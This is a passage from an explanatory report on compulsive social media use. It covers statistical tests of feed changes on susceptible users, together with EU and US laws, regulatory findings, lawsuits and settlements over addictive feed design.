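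Take the invented change from earlier, which raises wellbeing by 0.1 units for most users and lowers it by 1.0 for the susceptible 5%. Suppose wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of 5 units and the company won't accept a loss of more than 0.2 units for any group.

| | Everyone | Susceptible users |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed on each version | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Estimated effect | +0.045 | −1.0 |
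| Standard error | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| Lower bound | +0.037 | −1.04 |
| Bound needed to pass | Above 0 | Above −0.2 |
| Result | Pass | Fail |

The change would have passed if judged on the average alone, but it fails under this rule. The survey has to be very large only because the average gain is so small. With about 7,700 susceptible users on each version, a harmless change would have an 80% chance of passing the second test.

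The burden of proof matters when the group is small. With only 100 susceptible users on each version, the standard error would be 0.71, and a loss of 1.0 would not be statistically significant. A company that blocked changes only after proving harm would launch this one, but a company following the stricter rule could not launch it, because the results would not rule out a loss of more than 2 units.

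The rule could still fail if the company identifies susceptible users poorly. With the screening test from the earlier example, only 19% of flagged users would be susceptible, and the average effect across all flagged users would be −0.11, which passes. The company could correct for this if it knew how accurate the test was. Unflagged users, of whom about 1% are susceptible, would gain 0.09 on average. The flagged group therefore does 0.20 worse and contains 18 percentage points more susceptible people. Dividing 0.20 by 0.18 gives 1.1, the true gap between susceptible users and everyone else. This correction works only if the susceptible people the test misses respond in the same way as those it finds.

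Naming a few groups in advance and surveying enough of their members would work better than requiring a change to pass in the worst-affected of many groups, which a company might do if it didn't know which groups to name. If it checked 20 independent groups and a harmless change had an 80% chance of passing in each, the change would pass in all 20 only about 1% of the time.

Someone also has to choose the groups, the measure of wellbeing and the acceptable loss. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue that the people a recommender affects should help set its goals and evaluate it, instead of serving only as test subjects. People with eating disorders, for example, might care more about how often dieting clips appear than about a general wellbeing score.

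### Year-long comparisons

Small losses in safety can add up even if every change passes its own test. If 50 changes each reduced safety by the most Meta allows, the total loss would be about 13% for teenagers and 5% for users in general.

A holdout experiment can detect this by exempting a randomly chosen group of users from product changes and comparing them with everyone else. Moehring and colleagues want platforms to run such experiments continuously, each for at least 12 months, and to publish the overall results after an independent audit. Outside the United States, they also want platforms to measure and disclose the total harm that recommender systems do to groups at risk. Combining the two proposals would show whether a year of changes had increased compulsive use among people already prone to it, provided the company gave both groups a questionnaire at the start.

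A long comparison also gives habits time to form or fade, while a test lasting a few days may be too short. But the holdout group would miss improvements as well as harmful changes, so a company would need to make exceptions for urgent safety fixes. The groups also influence each other, because people in the holdout group see posts from friends and creators who are responding to the new version.

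### What protection costs

Some users would like the changed feeds less. Users reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, and chronological feeds lack the personalization that many people value. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, Jonathan Stray says that ranking by engagement often makes a better product, and that people who return over months or years are probably getting something out of it. That is a good reason to keep using engagement data, though it applies less well to people with a compulsive habit.

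Companies would also lose revenue. When TikTok tested its screen-time tools, an employee warned that they could reduce advertising income because the affected users saw ads. Rejecting the hypothetical change above would mean giving up extra use, most of it by the people the rule protects. A company that acted alone might lose users to its rivals without reducing the total time those users spend on social media.

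Restrictions can also deprive people at risk of support. Milton and colleagues note that many people with mental illness can't simply leave social media, because it is their best source of support when treatment is scarce and stigma is common. Limiting harmful content can also cut people off from communities that help them. A language model told to rank anything about eating disorders lower would probably demote recovery posts as well, and locking the app would keep a user from her support group along with her feed. Stopping autoplay at midnight while leaving messages and saved posts available would interrupt her scrolling and take away much less of that support.

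## What do laws, regulators and courts require?

Most laws that name addictive feeds protect minors, who are easy to define by age. Adults who struggle to stop scrolling are harder to define, so they mostly depend on duties that companies owe to all users. The European Union has gone furthest in imposing such duties. In the United States, most of the pressure on companies comes from state laws about minors and lawsuits over harm to young people.

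### The EU's duty to assess risk

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including serious harm to a person's physical or mental wellbeing, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The law's preamble mentions interfaces that may stimulate behavioural addictions.

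These duties protect users whether or not they have a diagnosis, and a risk can matter even if it affects a small minority. If 3.1% of users had problematic use, as Facebook once estimated for the United States, even the smallest platform covered would have about 1.4 million such users in the EU. A company that reported only a small average effect on wellbeing would therefore leave much of the risk unassessed.

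The DSA sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum number of dieting videos in a row. Companies write their own risk assessments, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether the largest platforms have done enough. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the assessment TikTok wrote in 2025. TikTok acknowledged that its feed can narrow to what it calls "Concentrated Content", and that repeated exposure may harm wellbeing even if every video follows its rules. It rated the risk from "online engagement" as medium-high before accounting for its safeguards and medium after.

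TikTok gave one set of ratings, covering both minors and adults, for the whole category, which combines extended use, concentrated content, social comparison and dangerous challenges. A single rating, like an average treatment effect, can hide a severe risk to a small group. TikTok also supported the lower rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola points out, its measures against repetition apply to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether someone still gets a fifth video on the same theme. A better measure would be how often users receive such runs of videos, reported separately for minors and people at risk.

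TikTok attributed the risk to adults to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". Users do influence their feeds, but Article 34 requires the company to assess how the recommender's design contributes to the risk, and TikTok gave little information about that.

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep such a feed as their default, because Facebook and Instagram kept switching them back to the profiling-based one.

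### Three preliminary findings

The European Commission has made three preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act that directly concern compulsive use or repeated exposure to harmful material.

| Date in 2026 | Service | Alleged failure | Changes the Commission wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | TikTok | Assessing and reducing harm from infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations | Disabling features such as infinite scroll "over time", effective breaks, including at night, and a modified recommender |
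| July | Facebook and Instagram | Reducing risks to mental health, including children's | Removing "addictive" features, with infinite scroll and autoplay the main targets |
| November | TikTok | Assessing and reducing harm from runs of similar videos, such as those about sadness or body image | A different way of running the "For You" feed |

In its preliminary February finding, the European Commission said that TikTok's assessment had left out signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). Night-time use is probably a better sign than total hours, as Facebook's survey suggested. The Commission also considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss. TikTok itself had reached a similar conclusion about its break videos.

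A briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May describes the Commission's provisional finding against TikTok as the first under the DSA to target key aspects of a platform's design. Articles 34 and 35 require less proof than a lawsuit over one person's illness. The Commission can establish a breach by showing that TikTok overlooked a foreseeable serious risk or chose ineffective safeguards, without proving that autoplay caused any user's insomnia. But if it orders a particular redesign, it will need some evidence that the redesign would reduce the risk, and the evidence on most feed changes is limited.

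TikTok rejected the February findings as "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). In July, the Commission found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to its users' mental health (Euronews, *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features*, 2026).

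The November finding is about what people see. The Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), describes a person who repeatedly watches or likes weight-loss videos. The system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest" and recommends more. This matches the interviews about "morbid curiosity" and the January 2026 audit, so the Commission has a good case that the mechanism exists. Judging whether TikTok assessed it adequately depends partly on internal documents. TikTok disputes this finding too.

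TikTok can now examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, depending on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, according to IT-Online. Stokel-Walker reports that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025. A fine of 6% of that amount would be about $11 billion.

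The process is slow. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024, more than two and a half years before the November finding. That finding was the fifth against the company, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), and TikTok has so far avoided far-reaching consequences. Another of the five, from July, concerns teenagers' accounts. Minors can make their accounts public, and TikTok can then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user, according to the Maltese data protection authority IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

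### Who counts as a vulnerable adult

The February and November findings both mention "vulnerable adults", a term the DSA doesn't define. The Commission can therefore consider someone with an eating disorder, someone going through a breakup, or someone who, for no obvious reason, can't stop scrolling. But because the law doesn't specify which groups an assessment must cover, companies are free to say little about any of them.

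The EU's AI Act is more specific. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also meets two thresholds:

1. Its objective or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a vulnerable person.
2. The distortion causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

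A feed can meet the first threshold through its effect alone, so the company in the cliffhanger example couldn't defend itself simply by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's preamble also covers harm that accumulates over time, so a court could consider a year of lost sleep rather than one late night.

The list of vulnerabilities is much narrower than the range of people at risk. The table shows how the list would probably apply to five users. Each of them would still have to meet both thresholds.

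| User | Vulnerability on the list? |
|---|---|
| A 14-year-old who can't stop scrolling | Yes, age |
| An adult with long-standing anorexia | Probably, as a disability |
| An adult in serious debt who keeps seeing gambling videos | Probably, as an economic situation |
| An adult who is lonely after a breakup | Probably not |
| An adult with compulsive use and no other condition | Probably not |

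For disability, the preamble uses a definition that includes long-term mental impairments which, together with other barriers, hinder full participation in society, so ADHD or depression could qualify but a few difficult weeks would not. The Commission's 2025 guidelines cover some temporary situations, such as over-indebtedness, but exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it. Another clause of the Act, which protects everyone, bans manipulative techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause significant harm. It is unclear whether ordinary ranking by watch time would count as such a technique, or as "exploiting" a vulnerability that the system has never identified. The maximum fine for either practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

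Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, courts normally judge a practice by its effect on the "average consumer", someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. They don't calculate this legal standard from data. In a 2024 case about loans and insurance, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can affect even the average consumer's decisions. But the standard still poorly describes a person who keeps scrolling against their own plans.

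The directive makes an exception for practices likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If the company could reasonably foresee the effect, a court judges the practice by the average member of that group. In the invented product test, use rose far more among susceptible users than on average, so the outcome could depend on whether the court judges by the average susceptible user or the average user overall. A company that analyses how different segments respond would find it harder to claim it couldn't have foreseen the effect. But because of the word "only", the exception might not cover a change that also keeps other people watching for a minute longer, and compulsive users may not be "clearly identifiable".

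### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

In November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing that directive with a Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in all 27 member states. The act would add nearly twenty new obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions on it. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

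The proposal would let users switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). This would help adults without requiring them to disclose a condition or the company to guess whether they have one. The proposal would also cover services other than the very large platforms, such as online games and shops.

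The control would help only people who use it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal on behalf of EDRi but argues that it leaves too much to users. The low take-up of existing optional tools supports this criticism. A law that required these features to be off by default, but let users turn them on, would reach far more people who don't recognise their own overuse.

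The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer losses a year, or roughly €30 for each person in the EU. The estimate includes the value of lost time, but it covers the whole proposal, from subscriptions to influencer marketing, so it doesn't show how much people would gain from a less compulsive feed. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds valuable ideas in the proposal but questions its scope, its coherence and how well it would protect people.

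### State laws on feeds for minors

New York and California passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. New York's SAFE for Kids Act was to take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issued final rules. It also restricts notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. California's law, SB 976, restricts notifications overnight and during school hours. At first it covers only users a company knows are minors, but from January 2027 companies must take reasonable steps to establish users' ages.

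Both laws broadly define an addictive feed as one that selects or ranks users' posts with information about the person viewing them or that person's device, with exceptions such as posts from accounts the person has chosen to follow. Whether people find it hard to stop is not part of either definition. A feed that ranked videos by whether a teenager would be glad to have seen them would therefore normally count as addictive, while one showing everyone the country's most popular cliffhangers would not. The definition is easy to enforce because an investigator can check what data a system uses without measuring compulsion, but it could discourage companies from designing better personalised feeds for minors.

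The main legal objection is that choosing what to show users is speech protected by the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated some content moderation as protected expression but did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand against a challenge by NetChoice, an industry group. The court held that whether a personalised feed is protected could depend on how each platform's system works, so NetChoice could not get the feed provisions blocked for all its members at once. The court blocked a requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own lawsuits against the law that November.

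State courts have faced the same question in consumer protection cases against TikTok. Fourteen states sued the company in October 2024, and nearly all have defeated its motions to dismiss. Those rulings only allow the cases to proceed. If their reasoning holds, a feed that ranks posts automatically by users' behaviour would have a weaker claim to protection than one that promotes posts for their compassion or accuracy. States could then most easily regulate the kind of ranking that raises the most concern about compulsive use.

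### Trials over harm to young people

American plaintiffs have mostly targeted features such as infinite scroll and notifications. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so a claim about dieting videos faces an extra obstacle. US litigation therefore tends to focus on how much time young people spend on a platform, while the Commission's November finding deals directly with the content they see.

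In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. The jury awarded her $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law, but that case was mainly about the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's platforms.

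A personal injury trial examines one person's susceptibility, while a regulator assesses a whole platform. American courts generally make a liable defendant pay for the full harm it caused, even if the victim was unusually fragile. The victim still has to prove that the product caused harm, and the defence can blame her other difficulties instead. In K.G.M.'s case against Meta, the company argued that her problems came from her home life. The jury disagreed, but its verdict concerns her history and doesn't establish how often the apps harm other users.

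K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. Google, Meta, Snap and TikTok settled the first federal bellwether brought by a school district, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies. The next, brought by a district in Tucson, Arizona, is due in January 2027.

### Meta's settlement with the states

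Meta settled its largest case in August 2026, in the second week of a federal trial involving California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) explains that the agreement resolved claims by four dozen states. Jurors had already heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, but they never decided whether Meta had broken the law.

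The $18 billion reported for Meta's settlements is a maximum. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) divides it into up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and more than $1 billion for Texas, which settled separately. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), Meta must pay $12.19 billion of the $17.1 billion over ten years. It owes the rest only if other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments.

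Meta will pay $4.9 billion more if its rivals also settle, but it has reason to want the same limits everywhere, because a company that restricts teenagers' use alone risks losing them to other apps. Newsday (2026) reports that Meta urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt similar measures. The guaranteed payments average about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The largest fine the EU could impose on the same revenue would be about $12 billion, roughly what Meta will pay these states over a decade.

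The product changes may matter more than the money. Besides the two-hour limit and night block for under-18s, Meta must hide like counts by default, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The appeals court had blocked a similar requirement in California's law, but a company can agree in a settlement to measures that a state might be unable to impose by statute. The judgment, which a court can enforce, took effect on 27 August and gave Meta six months to make the changes.

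The changes begin in December 2026 with a feed without recommendations. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, quotes Instagram's description of a Home or Reels feed that contains only posts from accounts a teenager follows, in chronological order. Teenagers have to choose this feed unless a parent who supervises the account makes it the default, and even then they can open the recommended feed. Few people use other optional tools, so most teenagers will probably keep the recommended feed unless a parent changes the default.

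In PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids*, Yaël Eisenstat of the Cybersafety Research Center, which has audited dozens of platforms' safety tools, says it is too early to judge whether the package will work. Researchers say some of Meta's earlier protections were ineffective or did not work as advertised. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that the settlement also leaves open thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts.

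### Why age is easier to regulate than susceptibility

An age limit gives companies and courts a clear test, and it protects teenagers who have no diagnosis or don't realise they have a problem. But age is a crude measure of risk. In the European school survey, 11% of pupils had problematic use, so a rule for all pupils would cover about eight without problematic use for every one with it. That may be acceptable for a night block, since most teenagers should be asleep anyway, but a stricter rule would need more justification.

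Companies also have to know who is a minor. TikTok's risk assessment defines younger users by the age they declare, so a 15-year-old who claims to be 19 counts as an adult. Better age checks would identify more of these minors but would also require many adults to prove their age.

The larger gap is that Meta's new limits would end at 18. The women interviewed about unhelpful TikTok videos were aged 18 to 25, and those who appeared to gain the most from leaving Instagram were 18 to 24, so the limits would protect none of them. A 17-year-old with anorexia would lose the night block and the two-hour limit on her 18th birthday, even if her condition had not improved.

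Legislators could copy gambling law and require platforms to identify adults at risk, but platforms would have less reliable data than gambling operators and would face strict limits on inferring health conditions. Under the DSA, the Commission could take a less intrusive approach and treat a company's risk assessment as inadequate unless the company had surveyed a sample of consenting users about compulsive use and reported separately how its feed affected those with high scores. The company could then change the feed for everyone without giving each user a risk score. Article 40 of the DSA also lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks, so they could check part of the company's work.
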